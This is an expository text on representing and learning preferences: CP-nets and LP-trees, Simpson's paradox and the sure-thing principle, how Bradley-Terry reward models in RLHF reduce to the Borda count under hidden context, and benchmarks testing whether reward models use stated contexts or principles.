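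A lexicographic preference tree, or LP-tree, ranks two outcomes by the most important attribute on which they differ, like the earlier tree for work trips and holidays. It uses no numbers, but because it ranks every pair of outcomes, it can still include preferences the person never stated. If breakfast is the most important of ten hotel features, a hotel with only breakfast ranks above a hotel with all nine of the others. This ranking records the traveller's preference if she said that breakfast matters that much, but if a program chose the order of importance, the tree fills the gaps in what she said as arbitrarily as a score does.

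Gimenez and Mengin also propose smaller networks that store only the best value in each row, which is all the sweep needs. A diner might rank white, rosé and red in that order with fish soup, and white, red and rosé with vegetable soup. The smaller network records only that white is best with either soup, so it doesn't need the arrow from soup to wine. It can still complete a half-finished order, which is what online product configurators do. But if the white wine runs out, the network doesn't record which of the other two she prefers.

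### When constraints exclude the best outcome

A sweep can handle a fixed value but not a general constraint, such as a budget or a list of set menus. Several undominated outcomes may then remain. Suppose a restaurant offers only three menus:

- meat with vegetable soup and white wine;
- fish with vegetable soup and red wine;
- fish with fish soup and red wine.

The diner's rules put the third menu below the other two but don't rank those two against each other. A program can show her both, whereas a consistent score without ties would rank one above the other.

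Listing the undominated outcomes can be slow. Each time the program finds a new feasible outcome, it has to check whether any outcome already on its list ranks above it. Ahmed and Mouhoub propose two ways to avoid these checks. One is to ask the user about each pair of attributes whose relative importance the net does not specify. The answers yield a total order and a single best outcome. Ten independent attributes have 45 such pairs, but a user who lists the attributes from most to least important answers all 45 questions at once.

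The other way is to start from an LP-tree. The program tries the best value of the most important attribute first and backtracks whenever the constraints rule out a choice. The first complete outcome it finds is better than every other feasible one, so the search is no harder than finding an outcome that satisfies the constraints. Both methods give a definite answer because the user, or somebody else on her behalf, has supplied the missing judgments about importance.

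### "Could be better" and "is better"

Dominance queries and ordering queries about a pair of outcomes differ greatly in difficulty. A dominance query tests whether the stated preferences imply that o is better than o′. An ordering query tests only whether one can rank o above o′ without contradicting those preferences. For an incomparable pair, the answer to the dominance query is no in both directions, and the answer to the ordering query is yes in both directions.

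A consistent score is enough to answer ordering queries, because putting the outcome with the higher score first never contradicts the stated preferences. But as with the penalties described earlier, a higher score doesn't show that the stated preferences rank the two outcomes at all. A program that reports "you prefer o" because o has the higher score is answering a dominance query with evidence that is sufficient only for an ordering query.

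Ordering queries in an acyclic net can also be answered without a score. Boutilier and colleagues look for an attribute on which o has the better value while the two outcomes agree on all of that attribute's ancestors. If there is one, placing o above o′ is consistent with the stated preferences. The main course is such an attribute for the unranked dinners, so the meat dinner can go first. Putting the fish dinner first would also be consistent, but the test doesn't detect this. The test always shows that at least one of the two orders is consistent, in time proportional to the number of attributes n.

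This is enough to sort m products into a list that never contradicts the customer's preferences, in time proportional to nm². Boutilier and colleagues argue that a seller who wants to present products from best to worst needs nothing stronger. But the list also orders products that the customer's preferences leave unranked, and she may take that order as a judgment about what she prefers.

Dominance queries usually require searching for a chain of improving flips. The table shows how hard these queries are for two-valued attributes. Boutilier and colleagues assume a limit on the number of parents in the acyclic cases, and the last row comes from Goldsmith and colleagues.

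| Pattern of arrows | Difficulty of dominance queries |
|---|---|
| Tree, with at most one parent per attribute | time proportional to n² |
| No loops, even if the directions of the arrows are ignored | polynomial time |
| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Polynomially many directed paths between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic net | at least as hard as NP-complete problems; exact difficulty left open |
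| Cycles allowed | PSPACE-complete |

Trees are easy to search because the program never has to undo a step. It starts from the outcome that is supposed to be worse and sets aside any attribute at the bottom of the tree that already has its target value. It then flips an attribute to a better value, choosing one with no improvable attributes below it. Any sequence of flips that reaches the target must include this one. Some queries on a simple chain of n attributes need a number of flips proportional to n², so no method that writes out the flips can be much faster.

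When a variable has two parents, a wrong step can force the program to start again. Boutilier and colleagues describe someone who prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones. He wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. Suppose the program has to get from a white jacket, white trousers and a red shirt to a black jacket, white trousers and a white shirt, and each change must be an improvement. It can do this by changing the jacket and then the shirt. If it changes the trousers to black first, it has to return to the start, because changing them back would make the outfit worse.

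The length of these chains is related to the size of the numbers in a score. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a chain with no unnecessary flips, the number of times a two-valued attribute flips is at most one more than the total number of flips among its children. In the worst case, the smallest whole-number penalties grow by the same rule. Nets with many rejoining paths can therefore require both large numbers and long searches.

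### How far apart are two sets of preferences?

Loreggia and colleagues propose measuring the distance between two CP-nets. One use is to compare a person's preferences with priorities that should override them, such as ethical principles or laws. In their example, an organization checks a hiring committee's preferences among candidates against guidelines on gender and minority diversity. A large distance would signal a conflict, and a program could then suggest a more compliant decision.

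Their distance extends Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Each pair of outcomes contributes

- 0 if both nets rank it the same way or both leave it unranked;
- 1 if they rank it in opposite orders;
- a penalty p, at least 0.5 and less than 1, if only one of them ranks it.

The total is then divided by the number of pairs that at least one net ranks. The lower limit on p keeps the distance between two people from exceeding the sum of their distances to a third. Suppose one person prefers x to y, a second leaves x and y unranked, and a third prefers y to x. The first and third are 1 apart, and each is p from the second, so 2p must be at least 1.

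For example, a second diner might also prefer fish soup but want white wine with either soup. The two diners disagree about the wine with vegetable soup, which adds 1 to the distance between their preferences. The original diner ranks fish-red above vegetable-white, but the second leaves that pair unranked, which adds p. With p = 0.5, the distance is 1.5 out of 6, or 0.25.

Computing this distance exactly is hard. Loreggia and colleagues show that no polynomial-time method can even decide whether it is zero unless P = NP. They offer two approximations that a program can compute from the tables. One gives each net a complete ranking, putting the same attributes first in both, and counts the pairs that the two rankings put in opposite orders. For the two diners, it ranks fish-red above vegetable-white in both nets, so it finds one disagreement out of six, or about 0.17. Because a complete ranking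 fills every gap, this approximation misses the difference between a preference and a gap. In their experiments, the approximations' average error never exceeded 10%.

A small distance is weak evidence that a committee obeys the law, because the measure counts every pair equally. Suppose there are ten two-valued attributes, and a committee departs from the guidelines about the last one for only one combination of values of the other nine. The approximate distance is 1/523,776, even if the law was written for exactly that case. Anyone checking whether the committee obeys the law also has to look at which pairs differ.

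Laws can also treat one violation as worse than another. In the town that forbids dogs, anyone who has a dog anyway must have a fence, while houses without dogs should have none. Philosophers call the rule that dog owners must have a fence a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only when someone has broken another rule. A score of 1 for full compliance and 0 for everything else would rate a fenced dog the same as an unfenced one. Calegari and colleagues use a CP-net with an arrow from dogs to fences, the same structure as in the soup-and-wine dinner. It ranks the four cases, with no dog and no fence best and a dog without a fence worst.

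### The case for a single number

Speed is the most obvious advantage of a score. To sort a million products with twenty attributes, a program that uses one table entry per attribute looks up about 20 million entries and then sorts a million numbers, which takes roughly 20 million comparisons. Sorting the same products by ordering queries on every pair would take about 10 trillion steps. Adding a new product is also easy with a score, because the old scores don't change.

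Numerical scores can also record trade-offs that CP-nets can't. A traveller who will pay up to 30 dollars more for a hotel with breakfast has compared hotels that differ in both price and breakfast. A score can record this by making breakfast worth 30 dollars. Collecting such judgments takes longer than collecting simple rules, but it replaces arbitrary numbers with ones based on the person's preferences. For risk, numbers based on answers to a few questions about gambles can likewise replace those that a program chose only to avoid reversals.

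John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, admitted in 1944 that people may be unable to compare some options. They thought a theory with several utilities was possible but called it "more complicated and less satisfactory" and left it undeveloped. A set of utilities may not identify a best option, but a program that controls a machine or answers thousands of customers a second still has to act.

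Gaps can also lead to bad sequences of choices. The traveller doesn't rank a hotel with only a pool against one with only breakfast, or against one with breakfast and parking. If she has booked the hotel with breakfast and parking, she might exchange it for the hotel with the pool, and later exchange that for the hotel with only breakfast. Neither exchange goes against her preferences, yet she ends up with a hotel she considers strictly worse than her first. A program that always follows one consistent score would never make both exchanges.

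She could also protect herself by refusing any hotel that is worse than one she has already given up. This rule lets her preferences stay incomplete, but the program has to keep a record of her earlier bookings. A score prevents the loss without that record. It does so whether it ranks the pool hotel above both of the others, between them or below both, so preventing the loss is not evidence that it ranks the pool hotel correctly.

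## What happens when the score leaves out the condition?

Suppose a restaurant asks its guests whether they prefer white or red wine but doesn't record which soup they are eating. Guests with fish soup prefer white, and guests with vegetable soup prefer red, but the pooled record contains only the percentage who prefer white. A score fitted to this record has one number per wine, like the additive scores that failed for a single diner. Here, adding a table for the soup wouldn't help, because the data don't include the soup. The same problem arises when people with different tastes give the judgments and nobody records who gave which.

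### When one wine is better with either soup

Pooling looks harmless if the same option is better under every condition. The statistician Leonard Savage stated a similar idea in 1954 as the sure-thing principle. If a person prefers one act to another when she knows that an event occurs, and also when she knows that it doesn't, she should prefer that act when she doesn't know whether it occurs. In his example, a businessman is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew that the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew that the Republican would win, so he should buy without knowing.

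In 1972, the mathematician Colin Blyth described a betting game in which this advice loses money. The records of a restaurant can serve for such a game:

| Wine | Satisfied guests with fish soup | Satisfied guests with vegetable soup | All satisfied guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9 of 10 (90%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | 36 of 100 |
| Red | 72 of 90 (80%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 74 of 100 |

A player chooses a wine, draws the record of a random guest who drank it, and wins a dollar if that guest was satisfied. She would choose white if she knew the guest had fish soup, and also if she knew the guest had vegetable soup. But if she doesn't know which soup the guest had, red gives her a 74% chance of winning and white only 36%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

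Red wins because choosing a wine changes the likely soup. A guest who drank white probably had vegetable soup, which left most guests dissatisfied. Blyth concluded that the sure-thing principle does not apply to options that involve sequential operations, such as drawing a record and then betting on it. Pearl (2016) gives a more exact limit in *The Sure-Thing Principle*. The principle holds if the event is equally likely under both acts. Each act's average utility then gives the conditions the same weights, so an act that is better under every condition is also better on average.

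Serving white wine instead of red doesn't change which soup a guest has. If half the guests have fish soup, and guests with the same soup are otherwise alike, serving everyone white would satisfy 60% of them, and serving everyone red would satisfy 50%. A program that used the pooled percentages would still recommend red to everyone, even though white is the better choice with either soup.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a stricter limit, that the conditions must be independent of the acts. Pearl considers this excessive because it would rule out any study in which patients with certain characteristics are more likely to seek treatment. Soup and wine are also correlated in the restaurant's records, but the correlation does no harm once the program compares guests who had the same soup. According to Pearl, Savage denied that Blyth's game was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is a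 counterexample to the principle as Savage worded it, but not to the causal version.

Asking each guest to compare both wines with the same soup avoids this error. White would then win most comparisons with fish soup and most with vegetable soup, and so most overall. Comparisons have other problems when the better option changes with the condition.

### How comparisons become scores

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each reply a number. Further training then makes replies with high numbers more likely. The usual reward model relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

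P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1 raises the chance to 73%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded judgments most probable, which means minimizing the sum, over all judgments, of

log(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))).

The model attributes disagreement to noise. If people in fact disagree because their soups differ, we can still work out what the scores will be. Suppose that the data contain every pair equally often and that each option may have any score. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged to first order. For each option A, this gives

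Σ P(A beats C) = Σ (observed share of comparisons with C that A won),

where both sums run over all the other options C. The model may be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets every option's total right.

If we add one half to each side, as if A had also tied with itself, the left side becomes F(r(A)), where F(t) is the sum of 1 / (1 + e^(−(t − r(C)))) over all options C, including A. F is the same function for every option, and it increases with t. One option therefore has a higher score than another exactly when it won a larger share of its comparisons.

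Ranking options by their share of wins is the Borda count, a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation above to Ernst Zermelo and say that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it. Zermelo, Bradley and Terry assumed that the judgments followed the model, but the argument about the ranking doesn't need that assumption.

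### Frequency instead of strength

Suppose that in 70% of the judgments A is better than B by 1 unit of utility, and in the other 30% B is better than A by 10. The fitted scores differ by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, in favour of A. The average utilities differ by

0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3,

so B is better on average. The score records how often A wins, not by how much.

If B's advantage were 2 instead of 10, A would be better by 0.1 on average. The comparisons would be the same, so no method that uses only them can rank the two options correctly in both cases. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this result, which holds even with unlimited data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) applies similar reasoning to two versions of a chatbot, each of which is better on one prompt. Comparisons don't determine which version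 is better overall, but data on how much people would pay for the better reply do.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students about college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the grant to afford college.

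Average utility is not always the right standard either. If all the judgments come from one diner, questions about gambles can put her preferences with different soups on one scale. When they come from different people, somebody has to decide how one person's units compare with another's, and that decision can change which option ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Their narrower point is that designers shouldn't read a fitted score as an average utility.

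The score and the average utility rank the options in the same order in one important case. Each option's utility in a given circumstance deviates from its own average by some amount. The orders match if these deviations are independent across options and have the same distribution for each, and a mild further condition holds. Random errors of judgment may fit this description. The soup's effect doesn't, because the soup makes one wine better and the other worse at the same time.

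### How a third option changes the order of two others

Let A be white wine, B rosé and C red. Suppose 51 guests with fish soup rank them A, B, C, and 49 guests with vegetable soup rank them B, C, A. If every guest compares every pair, the results are:

| Wine | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Share of all comparisons won | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
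| B | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

A beats each of the others in direct comparison, yet B has the highest score. The fitted model predicts that B will beat A 67% of the time, but B actually wins 49% of the time. B scores higher because of its wins against C. If the restaurant took C off the list, A would have the higher score.

Whether B is a bad choice depends on what the waiter knows. If he has to pour one wine for every table, B is a sensible compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 49 guests. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours options with broad acceptance, and they mention the classic criticism that such options can be bland. But a waiter who can see the soup should pour A for the 51 guests with fish soup, who all prefer it to B even though the score ranks B higher.

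In this example, every guest ranks C directly below B, as they would a slightly worse copy of B. A chatbot's replies often include near-copies, because a program can phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to replies with many close neighbours, but it assumes that people divide almost evenly between near-copies. Here all 100 guests prefer B to C, so the correction would not help. B would still come first with half the weight on A and a quarter on each of B and C.

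Further training can magnify a small difference in scores. In the standard formula, the new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β sets how strongly training follows the score. Suppose A and B are two replies that a chatbot is equally likely to give, and β is 5. After training, the chatbot would give B about 35 times as often as A, even though 51 people in 100 prefer A.

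People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 51 guests who like A best claimed to rank the wines A, C, B, A would win 102 comparisons, C 100 and B 98. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives the people who supply the judgments an incentive to misreport their preferences.

The score can rank options in the wrong order even when majority preference and average utility agree on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct an example with three options. The first has utility 10 in 60% of circumstances and 0 in the rest, the second has utility 3 in 90% and 1 in the rest, and the third always has utility 2. Their averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and in each pair the option with the higher average wins most of the comparisons. But the second option wins 65% of its comparisons overall and the first wins only 60%, so the second gets the highest score.

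### Detecting a hidden condition

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's judgments but is not an input to the reward model, such as the person's identity, the date, the criterion they were applying or a momentary mistake. They prove in their main theorem that a Bradley-Terry score combines the judgments from all the hidden contexts by the Borda count. The theorem also covers training with a penalty on large scores. The penalty guarantees that a best fit exists. Without it, the score of an option that won every comparison would rise forever.

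They tested the theorem on artificial options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, an option's utility equals its number. At 0.8 and above, a coin toss decides whether the utility is twice the number or zero, so the average utility still equals the number. Option 1 therefore has the highest average utility, but under the Borda count it wins only 55% of comparisons, the same share as option 0.45. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from the average utilities.

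One remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each option a distribution of possible scores instead of a single score. In one version, the model learns the mean and variance of a bell curve for each option. In the other, it learns a probability for each of ten fixed scores. In both, the chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds one from B's. Conflicting judgments lead to wide distributions. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread can remain however much data the model receives.

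To test the method on language, they used a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons concern which reply is more helpful and half concern which is more harmless. They trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, without giving the models the criterion for each comparison. They then collected 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into producing something harmful. Each pair contained one safe and one harmful reply. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the harmful reply got the higher score.

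| Method | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

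The cautious versions rank each reply by the score it has only a 1% chance of falling below. A harmful reply may have a higher mean score than a safe one because it answers the question, but its distribution is wider because the two criteria conflict, so its low end can fall below that of the safe reply. The improvement came from this caution, since the distributional models had higher jailbreak rates than the single-score model when they ranked replies by the mean.

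The spread also showed that something was missing from the data. In the bell-curve models, the replies themselves explained a 0.89 share of the variation in scores with helpfulness data alone and 0.77 with harmlessness data alone, but 0.53 with both. The models with ten scores showed the same pattern.

The researchers altered the data behind these results to hide the criterion. In the original dataset, most of the harmlessness comparisons involved prompts that people had written to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward models could infer the criterion from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers had the language model GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 and the human annotators applied the same criterion, their labels agreed only 63% of the time, which the researchers say is similar to the agreement between researchers and annotators in the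 original study. The experiment is better evidence of what happens when a condition is hidden than of how often that happens in practice.

Caution also works better for this problem than for the wine. People disagree more about the harmful reply than about the safe one, so avoiding disagreement leads to the safe one. But people disagree equally about white and red wine if each suits one soup. A wide distribution would give the restaurant a reason to look for what it had failed to record, but wouldn't help it choose which wine to pour.

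### What limited models and richer questions change

The link with the Borda count assumes that each option's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes its scores from features of the reply, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that such a model can rank B above A even though everyone prefers A. Suppose length is the only feature, and the score must rise or fall steadily with it. Suppose also that everyone ranks four replies, from best to worst, in the order 50 words, 110 words, 100 words, 300 words. Five of the six comparisons favour the shorter reply, so the fitted score falls with length and the 100-word reply scores higher than the 110-word one, even though everyone prefers the 110-word reply.

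Unrestricted scores can't contradict a unanimous preference, because a reply that everyone prefers to another wins a larger share of comparisons. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) also reports that fitted scores can contradict consistent majority preferences, even when the data contain every pair equally often. But the fault may lie in the loss function rather than in scores as such. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy showed that suitably reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can restore agreement with both unanimous and majority preferences.

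Other researchers change the questions. If white and red each win half of the comparisons, the guests may all be indifferent and answer at random, or half may strongly prefer white and half red. One answer per guest can't distinguish these cases. If the restaurant asks each guest twice during the same dinner, the two answers will agree about half the time in the first case and almost always in the second. The restaurant only needs to know which answers came from the same guest at the same dinner, not what the soup was. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about people's utilities, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole mix of tastes. The time people take to answer can also indicate how strong their preferences are.

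### When missing information creates a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no score fits. In the earlier example, each of three soups gave a different ranking of white, rosé and red, and the majority preferences formed a cycle. If the soups are equally common and nobody records them, a Bradley-Terry score ties all three wines, since each wins half of its comparisons. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that such a cycle exists whenever no option beats all the others in direct comparison.

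One response is to give up the score and use a maximal lottery, which chooses at random with probabilities set so that no alternative would beat the choice more than half the time. For the cycle, it picks each wine a third of the time, and for the 51 and 49 guests, it always picks A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues for this approach with an example in which three of five people choosing a colour like blue best, but the Borda count selects red. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method, applies the same idea to chatbots.

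Halpern and colleagues report that maximal lotteries also have the best possible guarantee about average utility when each person makes one comparison and answers according to the Bradley-Terry model. The guarantee limits the loss in the worst case, but the method can still miss the option with the highest average. For example, when 70% of judgments favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 10, a maximal lottery picks A, even though B has the higher average. The method also can't match the wine to the soup when the soup is left out of the data, because it chooses each wine with the same probability at every table.

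A single person's preferences can seem to form a cycle for the same reason. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) studies people who care about what would have happened if they had chosen differently. For example, a doctor might consider it worse to cause a death with a new drug than to fail to prevent one by withholding it. Critics have objected that such preferences can be intransitive.

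Koch and colleagues illustrate the objection with three lotteries, each of which gives one of three numbers with equal probability:

| Lottery | Possible results |
|---|---|
| a | 2, 4, 9 |
| b | 1, 6, 8 |
| c | 3, 5, 7 |

Suppose someone chooses between two lotteries at a time. The lotteries' results are independent, and she cares only about getting a higher number than the other lottery would have given. Lottery a beats b in five of the nine combinations of results, b beats c in five, and c beats a in five. She therefore chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a.

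The cycle disappears if the description of an outcome includes the alternative. "Lottery a when the alternative was b" gives her a 5/9 chance of what she wants, and "lottery a when the alternative was c" gives her 4/9. She ranks all six such outcomes consistently, with the three at 5/9 above the three at 4/9. The cycle appears only when someone shortens both descriptions of a to "lottery a". Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over the full descriptions satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility, including transitivity, exactly when an expected counterfactual utility represents them.

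They also identify when one can safely drop the alternative. Her preferences between two options stay transitive for all lotteries, however their results are correlated, only if the utility is the sum of two parts. One part depends on the result she gets. The other may depend on both results but is the same whichever option she chooses, so knowing the alternative makes no difference to her decisions.

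Even with this defence, she could fall for a money pump like the stamp collector's, paying a little each time to exchange a for c, c for b, and b for a. She can avoid this if, at every step, she scores each lottery by how many of the other two it would beat on average. Each scores 5/9 + 4/9 = 1, so she has no reason to pay for an exchange. Koch and colleagues show that scoring lotteries against a fixed set in this way always gives transitive preferences, but her choice between two lotteries may then depend on a third that she can't currently choose.

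## Do learned reward models follow a condition when they are given it?

A restaurant that records each guest's soup can include it in the reward model's input along with the wine, so the model can rank white first with fish soup and red first with vegetable soup. A chatbot's developers can likewise add a description of the user, or of what a good reply should contain, to the text that the model scores. But a model that can reverse its ranking when the condition changes hasn't necessarily learned to do so, and tests since 2024 have found many models that rank two replies the same way under opposite conditions.

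### Choosing a context, then judging within it

People who compare the same two replies agree only about 65% of the time, according to Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. One reason is that prompts leave out a lot of context. The better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor, and annotators who don't know have to guess. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is supposed to apply in all conceivable circumstances, and Pitis and colleagues think that many judgments about chatbot replies, perhaps most, are not basic. They propose first choosing a context, such as "the user is a doctor", and then judging which reply is better in that context.

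The error of a reward model splits in the same way. Let Δ_z be the true difference in utility between two replies in context z, and let Δ be the average of these differences, weighted by the probability p(z) of each context. If hats mark the model's estimates, then

|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ Σ p(z) |Δ_z − Δ̂_z| + Σ |Δ̂_z| |p(z) − p̂(z)|,

where both sums run over the contexts z. The first sum measures errors of judgment within each context, and the second measures errors about which context applies. The proof adds and subtracts Σ p(z) Δ̂_z and then uses the triangle inequality.

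Suppose white is worth 3 points more than red with fish soup and 3 points less with vegetable soup, and nine guests in ten have fish soup. White is ahead by 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4 points on average. A model that scores the wines correctly with each soup but weights the soups equally gives the two wines the same average score. Its error is 2.4 points, all from the second sum.

Making a context more specific makes it easier to judge which reply is better, but harder to choose the right context. At the extreme, the context "the second reply is better" leaves nothing to judge, but choosing it requires deciding which reply is better, which was the original problem. Pitis and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off is smooth between the extremes. They hope that one context, such as a user profile, can settle many comparisons, so that annotators' time is better spent describing contexts than ranking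 replies. This works only if models judge accurately once they have the context.

### One prompt, two replies, opposite contexts

Pitis and colleagues built the "reasonable preference reversal" (RPR) datasets to test this. Each item has one prompt, two replies and two contexts that favour opposite replies. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first reply covers nutrition and history, and the second covers the economics of the pizza industry. In the criteria version, the context is a short statement of what the reply should include. In the scenarios version, the context is a situation that implies the criterion without stating it, such as a project for a nutrition class or a business competition.

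The language model GPT-4 Turbo wrote the contexts and replies, and was then prompted to filter out poor items. This left 10,167 items for training and 1,000 for testing. The researchers judged 100 comparisons from each version without seeing the labels, and agreed with 97% of the labels for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

Because the two contexts favour opposite replies, a model that isn't given the context can do no better than chance. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model ranked correctly. Mistral CARM is Mistral RM after further training on about 20,000 comparisons from the RPR training items and 13,000 ordinary ones.

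| Model | Criteria, no context | Criteria, with context | Scenarios, with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51.8 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 50.3 | 79.9 | 67.5 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 51.0 | 86.7 | 74.9 |
| UltraRM (13B) | 52.3 | 87.6 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2 | 90.1 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 51.6 | 92.5 | 81.1 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 51.1 | 98.5 | 96.2 |

The context helped every model. Scenarios were harder than criteria, since the model has to work out for itself what the user needs.

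These percentages can overstate how often a model reverses its ranking correctly, because a model that never reverses still gets one of the two contexts right. If a model's accuracy over both contexts is a, the share of items where it gets both right is between 2a − 1 and a. With scenarios, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy was 74.8%, so it reversed correctly in roughly 50% to 75% of the items. For Mistral CARM the range is 92% to 96%.

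Mistral CARM had an advantage because the same process produced its training and test items. Multifaceted Bench is a fairer test. It is a separate dataset that pairs replies written for different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. When given the system prompt, Mistral RM ranked 67.9% of these pairs correctly, and Mistral CARM, the same model with extra training, ranked 78.7% correctly.

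Context helps less in ordinary conversations, partly because someone has to supply the right context. Pitis and colleagues used 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two replies. Without a context, Mistral CARM agreed with 77.2% of the users' choices. With a context GPT-4 guessed from the prompt and the replies, it agreed with 78.1%. When GPT-4 also saw which reply the user had chosen, it agreed with 90.9%. Some of that last gain may come from contexts that reveal the user's choice, but the small gain from guessed contexts suggests that choosing the right context is itself a serious obstacle.

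### Instructions that models ignore

Pitis and colleagues also tried two unusual criteria. The first was an instruction to give nonsensical replies and random ratings, so a model that followed it would agree with the original labels half the time. The second was an instruction to give bad examples and rate poor replies highly, so agreement should fall far below half. The table gives the percentage agreement on Preference Bench, a dataset whose comparisons already include a criterion.

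| Model | No criterion | Random ratings | Poor replies rated highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 95.0 | 87.6 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 88.3 | 73.8 | 86.5 |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 89.4 | 80.8 | 50.5 |
| Mistral CARM (7B) | 91.3 | 54.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 91.6 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.4 | 49.3 | 30.9 |

The smaller Llama model ranked replies almost exactly as before, even when told to do the opposite. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, but its agreement fell only to 31%, whereas a complete reversal of its usual rankings would have brought it down to about 15%. No ordinary user would make these requests, so they test whether a model uses the criterion at all more than how it would perform in use.

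### Why the right ranking may not be learned

A reward model that receives the soup as input can score the same wine differently for different soups, but whether it learns to do so depends on the training data. Suppose 95% of the training comparisons come from guests with fish soup, who prefer white wine, and 5% from guests with vegetable soup, who prefer red. A model that ignores the soup can still get 95% of the comparisons right. Its average Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, at about 0.20, when it scores white higher than red by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. If the soups are equally common, its lowest loss is 0.69, which it reaches by scoring the two wines the same. A model that uses the soup can bring the loss close to zero in both cases, so using the soup can reduce the loss more than three times as much when the data are balanced.

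Prometheus-2 is close to the unbalanced case. Its developers trained it on 300,000 examples, each with a criterion. On Preference Bench, which resembles its training data, it ranks 95.0% of the comparisons correctly without the criterion and 95.1% with it, so it could do well in training while making little use of the criterion.

Results from training the same model on different data support this explanation. Pitis and colleagues trained one copy of Mistral RM on 40,000 comparisons with criteria from the collection that goes with Preference Bench, and its accuracy on Multifaceted Bench fell from 67.9% to 64.1%. The copy that became Mistral CARM was trained on fewer comparisons, mostly from items whose preferences reverse, but its accuracy rose to 78.7%.

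The training method matters too. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to rank replies by a written principle, such as a preference for clear language without jargon. Before this training, the model ranked 71.3% of pairs correctly on new principles. Reinforcement learning raised this to 81.9%, while supervised fine-tuning on the same data, which teaches the model to imitate example answers, lowered it to 62.3%. Both versions received the principle as an input, so the difference lies in how they learned to use it. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model trained by imitation memorized its examples.

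### Written principles

RABench, the test behind those figures, contains 50 principles that the model didn't see in training. Ten language models wrote replies to each prompt. Four models, either different from those ten or newer versions of them, then ranked the replies by how well they followed the principle. A ranking entered the benchmark if enough of the four agreed and two human annotators both accepted it. The benchmark has 1,002 rankings, equivalent to 31,806 pairs.

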